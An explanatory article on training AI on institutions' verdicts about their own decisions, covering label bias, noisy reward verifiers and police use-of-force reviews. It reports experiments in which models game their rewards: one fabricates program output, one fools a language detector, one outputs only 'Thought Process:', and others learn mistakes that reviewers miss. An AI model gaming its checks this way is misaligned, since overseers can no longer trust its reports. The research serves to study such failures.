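# Training AI on an institution's verdicts about its own decisions

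## What does it mean to train a system on an institution's own verdicts?

Institutions often judge their own decisions. A police department rules on whether an officer's use of force broke policy, an insurer hears appeals against its own refusals, and a higher court affirms or reverses a lower one. Developers of AI systems use these rulings as training data because each one looks like an answer to whether the decision was proper. A system trained on them learns to predict what the institution would approve. Whether it also predicts what was proper depends on how often the reviewers were wrong and, above all, on whether their mistakes follow a pattern.

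### The admissions program at St George's

An early example comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London, though it involved no machine learning in the modern sense. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean and an admissions assessor, began writing a program to do the first screening of applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, assessors rejected three-quarters of applicants on the written form alone, and about 70% of those interviewed got an offer. Franglen studied how he and his colleagues chose, wrote rules that imitated them, and adjusted the rules until the program's results matched theirs. In 1979 the school ran the program on the same applications that the human assessors graded, and it matched their grades 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program was doing all of the initial screening.

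The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. A non-European name added 15 points to an applicant's score, and being a woman added three on average. Higher scores were worse. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, discovered this in November 1986, when he happened to pass an open door while an administrator, William Evans, was scoring applications. In *A racist episode*, Collier (2020) recalls asking Evans to enter one applicant as a white man, which gave a score of 19 and meant an interview, and then as a non-white woman, which gave 37 and meant a rejection. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties.

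People inside the school had earlier chances to stop the program. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed it before the school formally adopted it and saw nothing wrong. Evans raised the discrimination internally in 1984, and his line manager told him to keep the matter confidential. When other staff noticed the rules about names and birthplaces, Franglen assured them that the rules came from past admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. The rules did come from that data, which is why the program discriminated.

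Before the year ended, Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body with powers under the Race Relations Act. The Commission published its report on 25 February 1988 and found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. Four days later a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its admissions procedures (Hansard, *St. George's Medical School*, 1988). In *A blot on the profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial reprinted by the AI Incident Database, Lowry and Macpherson (1988) wrote that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The program was, in their words, "not introducing new bias", since the panel had already been choosing applicants that way.

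The 90 to 95% figure persuaded the administrators that the program could replace the panel, and it was decent evidence of that. But it was almost no evidence that the program chose well, because it only measured how closely the program matched the panel. A version that always matched the panel would have scored higher and discriminated just as much. (IEEE Spectrum treats the figure as a rate of agreement and Lowry and Macpherson treat it as a correlation, which is a different quantity, but the objection applies to both.) Comparing St George's with other schools would not have suggested a problem either, since 12% of its students had non-European-sounding names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School.

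### From a decision to a learned behaviour

In machine learning, a label is information attached to each example that the system learns to associate with the rest of the example. Labels can come from experts, instruments or stand-in measures, and *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, warns that all of these can be biased.

An official makes a decision, such as using force during an arrest, and a reviewer rules it "within policy". A developer adds that ruling to a dataset beside the facts of the case, as the label, or the answer the system should give. Training on thousands of cases adjusts the system's internal settings until its answers match the reviewers' as closely as possible. For a new arrest with similar facts, the system then returns the answer those reviewers would probably have given.

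Franglen made the adjustments by hand. His program copied the panel's decisions directly, with no later ruling on whether they were sound. When a reviewer does rule on the decisions, bad habits can enter the data from either the official or the reviewer, though the reviewer may also catch the official's mistakes.

A *verdict label* is a training target taken from an institution's ruling on a case, such as "within policy", "sustained" or "affirmed". The *true status* of the case is whether the decision really met the stated standard. The developer wants the true status but trains on the verdict label.

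True status is relative to a written standard, such as a policy manual or a statute, and people may think the standard itself is bad. *Community-Informed AI Models for Police Accountability* (Graham, Alcocer and colleagues, 2026) describes a project to analyse body-camera footage of traffic stops in Los Angeles. The paper stresses that residents disagree about what conduct is appropriate, and that if only police officers label the examples, the models will reflect only police views. This concern goes beyond wrong verdicts, because a reviewer can faithfully apply a policy that half the city dislikes and the verdict label will still match the true status.

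Prediction is one use for a verdict label. Another is to score what a system does. The *reward* is a number that training pushes the system to make as large as possible. *ReGal* (2025), a project on predicting Indian court judgments, gives the simplest version: 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for an incorrect one. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, give partial credit. One part of their reward is

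exp(−ξ · |Ŝ − S| / S)

where S is the prison term the court imposed, Ŝ is the term the model proposes, and ξ is a constant that sets how fast the credit falls away. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the court got S right. If S was too long, the model earns the most by proposing a term that is too long by the same amount.

Nobody can get an official ruling on every answer a language model produces in training, so developers often train a second model, called a *reward model*, to score the answers. It learns from past judgments and then rates new behaviour. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), people compare pairs of plans for repairing harm that a computer-using agent has caused, a model learns to predict which plan they prefer, and the system picks the plan with the highest predicted score. If a police department's own reviewers took those people's place,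 the reward model would learn to predict what the department approves of, and it would rate conduct that the reviewers never saw.

### Who gives the verdict

The gap between a verdict label and the true status depends a good deal on the label's source. The most important sources are internal review, appeal and audit.

In an internal review, a supervisor or investigator judges a colleague's decision, mostly using evidence their organisation holds. Graham and colleagues note that police departments often own and control both the camera footage and the records, and that researchers and reformers treat administrative records as accurate even where there is evidence that they are not. Reviewers usually judge the decision against written policy and require some level of proof. *Predicting Police Misconduct* (Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig, 2024) explains that in Chicago a complaint is *sustained*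 when the investigation proves both that the alleged events happened and that the officer's conduct violated policy. Between 2010 and 2018, the city averaged 2,915 complaints a year about on-duty conduct, and investigators sustained 3.1% of them, or about 90 a year. They sustained 21.7% of complaints about off-duty conduct. Off-duty incidents may leave better evidence, or reviewers may be slower to fault ordinary police work, but we can't tell from these two percentages alone.

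An internal reviewer who disagrees makes trouble for a colleague and possibly for the employer. Collier was a whistleblower, not a reviewer, but his experience gives some idea of what a dissenting reviewer might face. Most of his colleagues shunned him, and he heard that he had brought the school into disrepute and forfeited any chance of a professorship. He did become a professor several years later and eventually received a public apology. *Remembering Dr Aggrey Burke FRCPsych (1943-2025)*, a tribute from the university, City St George's, credits Collier and Burke's report with prompting the inquiry. A *ratification* is a review in which an institution approves a decision that its own members made, and ratifying is nearly always easier for the reviewer than disagreeing.

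In an appeal, the losing side asks a higher authority to review a decision. Appellate judges sit on a different court and have little to lose personally by reversing, but the standard they apply restrains them. They work mainly from the record of the earlier hearing and defer to the judge who saw the witnesses. The Michigan Court of Appeals' *In re SJ, Minor* (2025), a case about parental rights, repeats the usual test for findings of fact, which is that a decision must be "more than maybe or probably wrong" to be reversed. *Renee Cloud v. Estate of Neil Buck Cloud* (2018), an opinion from the Northwest Intertribal Court System, quotes a federal court's version, under which the decision must strike the judges as wrong "with the force of a five-week-old, unrefrigerated dead fish".

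Read literally, the test requires judges to affirm a finding of fact that they think is probably mistaken. Other rules also let judges affirm a decision without deciding whether all of it was correct. The parent in the Michigan case raised a constitutional argument that she had not made at trial, so the judges asked only whether there had been an obvious error that affected the outcome. The trial court had also relied on two statutory grounds, although one sound ground was enough. The appeal judges upheld one and did not examine the other, but a dataset would record the whole case as "affirmed".

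Some appeals are decided by the same institution that made the original decision. A patient in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of the US health programme for older people, appeals a refusal to the insurer that issued it, and the insurer has to pay if it reverses its decision.

Auditors don't need a complaint to begin. They pull a batch of closed cases, or examine a whole procedure, and check it against the written rules. They usually work from files and seldom see the people involved, and they ask whether staff followed the procedure more often than whether the outcome was right. Internal auditors also answer to the management whose operations they assess. The committee that approved Franglen's program was doing something similar. Unlike complaints and appeals, audits can select cases at random, whatever the first verdict was, which produces a *random audit sample*. Sending those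 cases to someone outside the first reviewer's chain of command for a second judgment is called a *re-review*.

### Missing verdicts and wrong verdicts

Once a reviewer has ruled, the verdict either matches the true status or does not. For a police use-of-force case the possibilities are these:

| | The force met the policy | The force broke the policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer rules it proper** | Correct approval | False approval |
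| **Reviewer rules it improper** | False rejection | Correct rejection |

A *false approval* is a verdict that an improper decision was proper, and a *false rejection* is a verdict that a proper decision was improper. In both, the label is present in the data but wrong. The table excludes cases on which nobody ruled, because they have no label.

Labels are sometimes missing because an earlier decision determined whether anyone observed the outcome. Such data are said to have *selective labels*, and lending is a well-known example. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls consulting for a company that made very small loans and wanted to improve its decisions with machine learning. The company knew whether borrowers repaid the loans its officers had approved, but it had no repayment records for applicants they had refused. D'Amour could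 therefore check the model when it was stricter than the officers, but not when it was more generous.

An analyst can count gaps of that sort, but can't tell a wrong label from a right one just by looking at it. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* calls label biases "fundamentally unobservable" from observational data alone, since a difference between two groups might be real or might come from the labelling. Finding out which requires further evidence, such as an experiment or a closer reading of a subset of the records.

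Systematic errors do the most damage. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) defines label bias as systematic error in measuring the outcome of interest, and its main example is the use of arrests to measure crime. Suppose two people have the same arrest record and one of them lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. A model trained on arrests will correctly predict that this person is more likely to be arrested again. But if neighbourhood has little to do with offending, this person has probably committed fewer offences than the other, because fewer offences lead to the same arrest record there. The model would then rank the two people in the wrong order if it were used to predict crime.

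The arrest example also shows how a missing label can turn into a wrong one. An offence that the police never notice appears in the data as "no arrest" rather than as a blank, so a developer who equates arrest with crime wrongly labels it "no crime".

### Why "not overturned" differs from "right"

The same substitution happens with appeals, for example in health insurance. Medicare Advantage insurers require doctors to get advance approval for many treatments. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of refusals in 2024, and the insurers partly or fully overturned 80.7% of the refusals they reconsidered.

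About 115 of every 1,000 refusals went to appeal. The insurers reversed roughly 93 of those, at least in part, and upheld 22. Nobody appealed the other 885. A dataset that sorts refusals into "overturned" and "not overturned" will put 907 in the second group, though only 22 of them were upheld on appeal.

We don't know how many of the 885 unappealed refusals were wrong. If they resembled the refusals that people did appeal, the figure would be around 700. It would be far lower if patients and doctors mostly appeal the glaring mistakes, which seems likely to be at least partly true. "Overturned" is also an imperfect label for a wrong refusal, since a doctor may supply on appeal a document that was missing the first time. Still, the high reversal rate is evidence against the simple theory that an institution judging itself will always uphold its own decisions. These insurers reversed most of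 the refusals that people appealed, and the larger problem was that few people appealed.

Later figures show a similar pattern. MedCity News' *Insurers Denied 12-18% of Prior Authorization Requests in 2025* (2026) reports that appeals remained rare and that 67% of them succeeded in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes. Medicare Advantage insurers refused between 5% (Elevance) and 17% (UnitedHealth Group) of standard requests. That range may partly reflect different patients and treatments, and may partly reflect *leniency*, which is how often one decision-maker approves compared with others who see similar cases. If insurers differ in leniency, two identical requests could carry opposite labels because they went to different companies.

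In police complaints, "not sustained" can mean that the complaint was invented, that the event happened but broke no rule, or that an officer broke a rule but nobody could prove it. A developer who labels all three as proper conduct turns every unproven breach into a false approval.

### Where developers use verdict labels now

Police departments use early-warning models to flag officers at high risk of misconduct, and the one that Stoddard and colleagues built on Chicago data takes sustained complaints as a main target. In law, many researchers have worked on legal judgment prediction, which tries to infer the statute, charge and sentence from the facts of a case. Researchers have lately moved from predicting rulings to rewarding language models for matching them, as Kang and colleagues do with Chinese criminal judgments. *LegalEvolver* (2026) likewise bases part of its reward on whether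 the model names the right law articles, charges and prison terms. These criminal-law models are trained to match a court's decision about a defendant, so they are closer to Franglen's program than to models of appeals or complaint investigations, which are trained to match rulings on somebody else's earlier decision.

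## How does a reviewer's mistake become a learned behaviour?

If reviewers repeatedly make the same mistake on the same kind of case, a model trained on their verdicts can learn the mistake as it would any other pattern in the data. Simple algebra shows when this does serious damage and when it has little effect.

### Splitting a verdict into true status and error

Count "proper" as 1 and "improper" as 0. Then for every case

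verdict = true status + error

The error is 0 when the reviewer is right, +1 for a false approval and −1 for a false rejection. Given enough cases, standard training brings a model's prediction close to the average verdict among cases with the same *features*, meaning the recorded facts that the model receives. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the model ends up estimating

E[verdict | features] = E[true status | features] + E[error | features]

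where E[… | features] is the average over cases that share those features. The developer wants only the first term on the right, but the model returns the total.

Suppose reviewers' mistakes are random noise, so that they approve 10% of improper decisions and reject 10% of proper ones, whatever the facts. If one type of case is proper 90% of the time, they will approve 82% of those cases. If another is proper 30% of the time, they will approve 34%. A model trained on these verdicts will make predictions that are too close to 50% but still in the right order, and a larger dataset will reduce the scatter from individual mistakes.

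Suppose that 20% of the force officers use is improper in each of two districts. Reviewers in the first district catch all of the improper force, while those in the second approve three-quarters of it. The reviewers will then rule force proper 80% of the time in the first district and 95% in the second. A model trained on these verdicts will learn that difference as a fact about policing, and more data will only reinforce the error. Testing the model on verdicts left out of its training won't expose the problem, because 95% is the correct prediction of what the second group of reviewers will decide. A model that predicted the true rate of 80% for that district would score worse.

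A model can learn a reviewer's mistake even if the developer didn't choose to record what the mistake depends on. A model that never receives the reviewer's name can still learn that reviewer's leniency from the district, the shift or the stock phrases in the file, just as Franglen's program inferred race from surnames. The error becomes harmless noise only to the extent that it is unrelated to every feature, and many things might be related to it, including an officer's "clout", which Stoddard and colleagues tested for in Chicago.

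### What constant error rates do to a reward

A predictor copies the reviewers' mistakes about as often as they occur in its data. Reinforcement learning can make them much more common, because the system shifts towards the actions that earned the most reward, including any rewarded by mistake.

Let *p* be the chance that an action is proper, *a* the share of improper actions that reviewers approve, and *b* the share of proper actions that they reject. If an approval earns 1 and a rejection earns 0, the average reward for the action is

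p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

An action's expected reward is *a* plus (1 − *a* − *b*) times its chance of being right. If *a* + *b* is less than 1, actions that are more likely to be right get more reward. If the sum is exactly 1, every action gets the same reward, and if it is above 1, actions that are more likely to be wrong get more.

Take an action A that is right 80% of the time and an action B that is right 60% of the time. If reviewers approve half of all wrong acts and never reject a right one, A earns 0.90 and B earns 0.80. The gap has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.10, but training still favours A. (A developer who knew *a* and *b* could even undo the shrinkage by formula.)

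Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for a common way of training language models. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a *verifier*, which is a program or another model that checks answers, marks each one 1 or 0. Training then makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Subtracting the average removes the head start *a*, so only the slope matters. If *w* is the share of wrong answers, it changes over time roughly as

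dw/dt = −η · (1 − a − b)/σ · w²(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the spread of the rewards. Everything except 1 − a − b is positive, so the sign of that one quantity decides whether wrong answers die out or take over. In theory, a noisy but informative verifier slows learning down without changing where it ends.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python programming problems and flipping the verifier's marks at set rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems at the first attempt. These are the averages over five runs for each setting:

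| False approvals (a) | False rejections (b) | 1 − a − b | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

Learning reverses direction where the formula predicts. The noisy runs also finished below the clean one. Training stopped after two passes through the problems, so we don't know whether the noisy runs would have caught up with more training. Judging by the two rows at 0.3, false approvals may do more harm than false rejections even when the slope is the same.

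Other experiments also found that models can tolerate a lot of random error. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a 2025 experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a standard set of maths problems, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. With half the questions reversed, it learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed. The formula predicts only slower learning at that rate, so the slope doesn't fully explain the effect of random error.

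It also matters how the mistakes are grouped. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems and sometimes reversed the marks on every answer to a problem. Without reversals, the model scored 0.890 on separate problems, which is roughly the share of tests its programs passed. Reversal rates up to 20% lowered the score by less than one percentage point on average, and a 30% rate lowered it by about two, though the margins of error allow for larger losses. Reversing all the marks on a problem trains the model in exactly the wrong direction on that problem, but if this happens less than half the time, training still moves the model in the right direction on average. Reversing the marks on individual answers scrambles the comparisons between answers to the same problem, and it seemed to lower scores more. At a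 10% rate, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole-group reversals and 0.900 for training without reversals, although only two runs used individual reversals.

This offers little reassurance about verdict labels, for two reasons. First, a rising score doesn't prove that the rewards carried any information. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment where random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Researchers still dispute why. The training may have brought out habits the model already had, or the model may have seen the test problems before. Models from other families gained little or got worse, and of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

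The more important reason is that these researchers chose which marks to reverse at random, and made a new random choice each time. Plesner and colleagues point out that their controlled experiments don't cover a verifier with persistent blind spots. Institutions are likely to have such blind spots.

### When reviewers miss one action's mistakes

In the earlier example of actions A and B, reviewers might approve 20% of A's errors but 90% of B's because B's errors leave less evidence in the file. If they still never reject a proper act, the average reward is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.84 for A and 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.96 for B. Training would therefore push the system towards B, even though B is wrong twice as often.

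When reviewers never reject a proper act, an action loses reward only when it is wrong and a reviewer notices. That happens 16% of the time with A and 4% with B. Training minimises the mistakes that reviewers catch, and it can do this by teaching the model to make mistakes they miss. Reviewers approve 90% of B's errors here, but with A's figures unchanged, B would lose reward less often than A at any approval rate above 60%.

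A developer could not predict this failure from an average error rate. If the system starts by choosing A and B equally often, reviewers approve two-thirds of all its wrong acts, so 1 − a − b is about 0.33. A developer who measured this and applied the formula for constant rates would expect slow but successful learning. Instead, the system learns to choose B, the approval rate rises from 90% to 96%, and the share of acts that are actually proper falls from 70% to 60%.

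*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares random and patterned mistakes in a controlled experiment. The researchers trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where they could always compute the right answer, and corrupted the verifier in different ways. With an uncorrupted verifier, Qwen3-1.7B reached 85.6% accuracy. When the verifier approved a random half of all wrong answers, the model still reached 82.2%.

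False approvals that followed a pattern did far more damage. A verifier that accepted any answer within 10% of the true one left the model at 69.2%. By about the fiftieth of 500 training steps, nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass, so almost every answer earned full reward and the model had little left to learn from. A verifier that approved any answer containing the word "Certainly" left the model at 64.3%, and one that approved any answer containing "python" reduced it to 0.6%. The larger OLMo3-7B showed the same pattern.

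The two words had different effects because of the habits that came with them. The model rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then mostly did the sum correctly. The one rewarded for "python" began to write a program and then made up its output. Egashira and colleagues then tested 51 three-word phrases as triggers. Phrases that were common from the start and tended to accompany wrong answers led to collapse. Common phrases that accompanied right answers led to a plateau, and rare ones that accompanied wrong answers usually faded before they did harm. These results suggest asking how often a system trained on an institution's verdicts already does what reviewers over-approve, and whether that behaviour tends to go with good or bad decisions.

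The overall error rate did not reliably predict the outcome. In one test, the researchers halved the range of near-misses that the verifier accepted, leaving only those on one side of the true answer. The verifier made fewer mistakes at first, but the models ended up worse, probably because its mistakes were now all in the same direction. Inconsistent mistakes also did less harm. When the verifier approved "python" answers only half the time, the model stopped exploiting them and learned almost normally. A moderate bias in the reviewers' rulings may therefore do little harm to a system that would have to change its behaviour a lot to benefit from it.

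The models could mostly work around false rejections. When the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that fooled the language detector. Both improved at arithmetic after a delay. But if a verifier rejects everything in some area, the model gets no useful signal there. An institution that punished every instance of some proper practice would presumably teach a system to drop it.

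Some patterned errors are hard to exploit, and these do less damage. Gupta and Joshi describe a coding experiment with tests loose enough to pass some wrong programs. The loose tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems. In another experiment, Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones that the model itself had produced. Performance fell by 1.5 points when a tenth of the answers were replaced and by 9.8 points when all of them were. These wrong answers may resemble mistaken verdict labels more closely than coin tosses or trigger words do, since a wrong ruling stays in the file and tends to be plausible.

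The researchers could tell that training had gone wrong because a computer can check the answers to all of these tasks. With use-of-force rulings, the developer would see only the approval rate, which rises in each of these failures.

### Do automated judges lean towards approval?

Using a model in place of the institution's reviewers adds a second source of error, because the model might be too generous even if the institution's rulings were perfect.

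For *OSReward* (July 2026), Sun, Cheng and colleagues collected 1,019 recordings of AI agents attempting tasks on websites, phones and desktop computers. Three people independently labelled each recording as a success or a failure, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The researchers then had 27 models judge the same recordings, giving each model the last five screenshots and the agent's written reasoning and actions.

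Wrong approvals outnumbered wrong rejections three to one across all the judges, and about two to one among the strongest. Part of this gap arose because 57% of the recordings were failures, which gave the judges more chances to approve wrongly. Allowing for that, the pooled false-approval rate was still a little over twice the false-rejection rate. The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, made both errors at similar rates, approving 11.1% of failures and rejecting 8.9% of successes. At the bottom of the ranking, Qwen3-VL-30B approved 53.7% of failures and rejected 0.2% of successes. A few judges had a higher rate of false rejections than false approvals, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which rejected 19.1% of successes and approved 12.8% of failures.

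The lean towards approval was stronger on a subset of 284 difficult recordings, most of which the human labellers had disagreed about. Qwen3-VL-30B approved 98.5% of the failures in this subset and 98.8% of the successes. In the reward formula, those figures give a slope of 0.003, so a system trained on such cases would learn almost nothing about which runs had worked. Claude Opus 4.8 had a slope of about 0.39. Newer models are now available and may do better.

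The judges seem to have relied heavily on the agent's own account. When Sun and colleagues removed the agent's written reasoning and actions, 22.7% of the verdicts changed. Changing the screenshots altered only 5–7%, no more than rerunning the same judge did. The judges most often missed failed attempts that ended with a confident claim of success. An internal reviewer who works mainly from the account of the person under review is in a similar position.

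A majority vote of the top three judges beat the best single judge by only about one point, because the judges tended to be wrong about the same recordings. The researchers also fine-tuned a small model on cases where strong judges had agreed. This raised the share of failures it caught from 59.9% to 86.0%, though the model also began to reject more of the successes. So automated judges usually start out lenient, but training can make them less so.

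In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied what happens when a judge hears from only one side. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it, and a weaker model ruled on whether it was correct. The researchers compared this with a version in which a second strong model, a critic, said whether it agreed and why before the weaker model ruled. They tested five pairings of strong and weak models on 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles.

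One-sided argument made the judges more likely to agree with the proposer, whether or not the proposer was right. In three of the five pairings, adding a critic cut the judge's false-approval rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and left false rejections about the same. A second adviser who only argued for its own solution didn't have this effect on the programming problems, so the benefit probably came from the independent check rather than the extra text. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

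In the other two pairings the critic made no difference. Those critics were no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges tended to summarise the critics' comments without checking them. With one judge, gpt-oss-20B, the share of correct rulings that involved real checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. A critic evidently helps only if it is better informed than the judge and the judge checks what it says. Claude Opus 4.5 was an exception to the general leniency and started out too reluctant to approve correct answers. The study covers only the quality of the labels, and nobody trained a model on them.

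Simple rule-based checkers tend to err towards rejection. On one set of maths problems in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and approved no wrong ones, while a language model approved 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. R
ules fail when an answer is in an unfamiliar format, whereas language models approve wrong answers that sound plausible. Institutional verdicts are rarely simple enough for a rule to check, so developers who want to automate them will mostly use language models, which tend to err towards approval.

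Reinforcement learning can then train a model to exploit a judge's leniency. Gupta and Joshi report a run in which the judge too readily accepted the opening phrases of a reasoned answer, and 94% of the trained model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". Plesner and colleagues saw a milder version when they replaced their programming tests with model judges. Training with a larger judge brought the score to 0.871, close to the 0.900 reached with real tests. With a small judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while that judge's own marks kept rising. They trained with each judge only once, so the exact figures may not mean much.

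### Retraining on the institution's next verdicts

So far we have treated the training data as fixed. In practice, a developer trains a model on past verdicts, officials follow its advice, the same institution reviews the results, and its new verdicts go into the next round of training.

Retraining a predictor on fresh verdicts doesn't always make its bias worse. If reviewers rule on every case and their habits stay the same, the retrained predictor will have the same bias for each type of case as before. The bias can get worse when the model changes which decisions officials make or which cases anyone reviews.

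When the system chooses between actions A and B, the first round of training moves it towards B. The new records are then mostly of B, with few new examples of A, and have a 96% approval rate. Anyone reading the verdicts would think the system had improved and had correctly predicted that B would be approved.

The choice of which cases to review can create a bias even when the reviewers make no mistakes. Suppose 20% of incidents are improper on both the day shift and the night shift, but by chance the first year's data show 19% for days and 21% for nights. The department can review only half its incidents, so it chooses them with a model trained on that data, and the model ranks all the night incidents first. If the developer then records unreviewed incidents as proper, the second year's data will show 20% improper at night and none by day, so the gap will grow from two points to twenty without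 any change in conduct.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, October 2026) studies the version of this loop in which the labels stay missing. *Performative prediction* is the study of models that change the population they make predictions about, as when a lender's scoring model affects who improves their credit. Earlier work by Perdomo and colleagues showed that repeated retraining can settle on a stable model, one that best fits the data its own use produces. This happens if the population reacts weakly enough to changes in the model. But the proof assumes that the developer sees everyone's outcome, which is not the case with selective labels.

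Valdrighi and colleagues show how badly this can go with a very small example. Every applicant would repay. They differ in one feature, *x*, which is −1 for 90% of them and +1 for the other 10%. The model has a single adjustable number, θ, between 0 and some maximum *B*. It estimates the chance of repayment as

1 / (1 + exp(−θx))

and the lender accepts anyone whose score, θx, is at least 0. Because the model has only one number to adjust, raising its estimate for one group lowers it for the other.

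If the lender could see everyone's outcome, the best choice would be θ = 0. That gives everyone a 50% estimate, which is too low, but any increase in θ would worsen the larger group's estimates more than it would improve the smaller group's. At θ = 0 the lender also accepts everyone, so it keeps seeing all the outcomes and has no reason to change θ.

Suppose the lender starts with θ even slightly above 0. It accepts only the applicants with x = +1, and all of them repay. A higher θ always fits the data on those applicants better, so one round of retraining pushes it all the way to *B*. If *B* is 3, the model now gives the accepted group a 95% chance of repaying and the refused group a 5% chance, when the true figure for both is 100%. On the standard measure used in training, its average error over all applicants is about four times what it was at θ = 0, but its error on the applicants the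 lender can see is close to zero.

The population in this example doesn't react to the model, so the failure comes entirely from the missing labels. The example is also contrived, since most real models could raise their estimates for both groups. It proves that retraining on accepted cases can go as wrong as the model's limits allow, but not that it usually does.

Their proposed remedy is to keep refused applicants in the training data and assume something close to the worst about them, within limits set by similar applicants the lender accepted in the past. This relies on people with similar features having similar chances of repaying. In a simulation based on credit-score data, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, this method ended closer than any other method tested to the stable model that full information would have produced. But the lender has to know how quickly the chance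 of repayment can change as applicants' features change, and under a strict cut-off it can't learn this from accepted applicants alone. In one version of the experiment, the researchers estimated it by accepting a small number of applicants at random.

Random acceptance works for a lender because repayment doesn't depend on the lender's opinion. In the small example, a few loans to the refused group would expose the mistake as soon as the borrowers repaid. Suppose the label were instead a ruling by the lender's own review committee on whether each refusal was sound, and the committee upheld nearly all of them. The developer could then collect a verdict on every applicant, leaving no gaps in the data, and nearly every verdict would still support the model's refusal.

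## What do police records of use-of-force rulings contain, and what do they leave out?

The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) reviews every shooting by its officers, much like the hypothetical lender whose own committee rules on every case. Several layers of officials examine each shooting, and a civilian commission makes the final decision. A developer collecting verdict labels on these shootings would therefore find few gaps. Most other uses of force get a much lighter review, and some are never recorded.

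### One shooting from start to finish

On 8 April 2025 the California Highway Patrol asked the LAPD to help find three suspects in a hit-and-run. Jany describes what followed in *LAPD commission overrules chief's finding in shooting at Weezer bassist's ex*. Officers saw Jillian Lauren, an author with no connection to the crash, walking around her yard with a handgun. They shouted at her for several minutes to drop it. She fired one round in their direction, and Officers Joshua Wolak and Dorian Zhou returned twelve rounds from about 50 feet, wounding her in the arm. A neighbour's emergency call suggests that Lauren thought armed suspects were shooting at her.

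The LAPD classes such a shooting as a *categorical* use of force, its term for the most serious incidents. The category covers any use of deadly force, deaths in custody, and force that puts someone in hospital. A specialist unit, the Force Investigation Division, gathers the evidence and interviews the officers. The inspector general, who works for the civilian commission, monitors the investigation, and the district attorney separately examines whether anyone committed a crime. All of them depend on the supervisor at the scene to get started promptly. In this case the sergeant told his superiors about the shooting three hours late and did not make sure the officers involved gave interviews.

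The chief then gets a preliminary briefing. LAPD's *Administrative Order No. 1*, issued on 6 January 2026, renamed it from the "72-Hour Briefing" to the "Critical Incident Executive Briefing" and dropped the three-day limit, but did not change who rules on a case. The order explains that body-worn video lets the department interview officers later, after they have rested.

Some months after the incident, a Use of Force Review Board meets. It consists of a rotating group of high-ranking LAPD officials and one or two "peer" officers, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). The board sends a recommendation to the chief, who sends his own to the Police Commission, a panel of five civilians appointed by the mayor. In the July 2022 case described in LAPD's *Officer-Involved Shooting, FID No. 037-22* (2023), the chief adopted the board's recommendations 23 days after the board heard the case.

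The Los Angeles Police Commission sees more than the chief's letter. In one case report, it lists the full investigation, the officers' training records, the board's recommendations with any minority opinions, and separate advice from the inspector general. Senior LAPD staff also present the case and answer questions.

Chief Jim McDonnell found that both officers were justified in shooting at Lauren. The commission unanimously ruled the shots out of policy and ruled four to one that the officers should not have drawn their guns. Officials don't usually explain such decisions in public, and the chief decides on discipline but rarely discloses it because of state privacy law. In July 2026 the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office concluded in *Non-Fatal Officer Involved Shooting of Jillian Shriner*, which uses Lauren's married name, that the officers had acted in lawful self-defence.

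### How a lawful shooting can break policy

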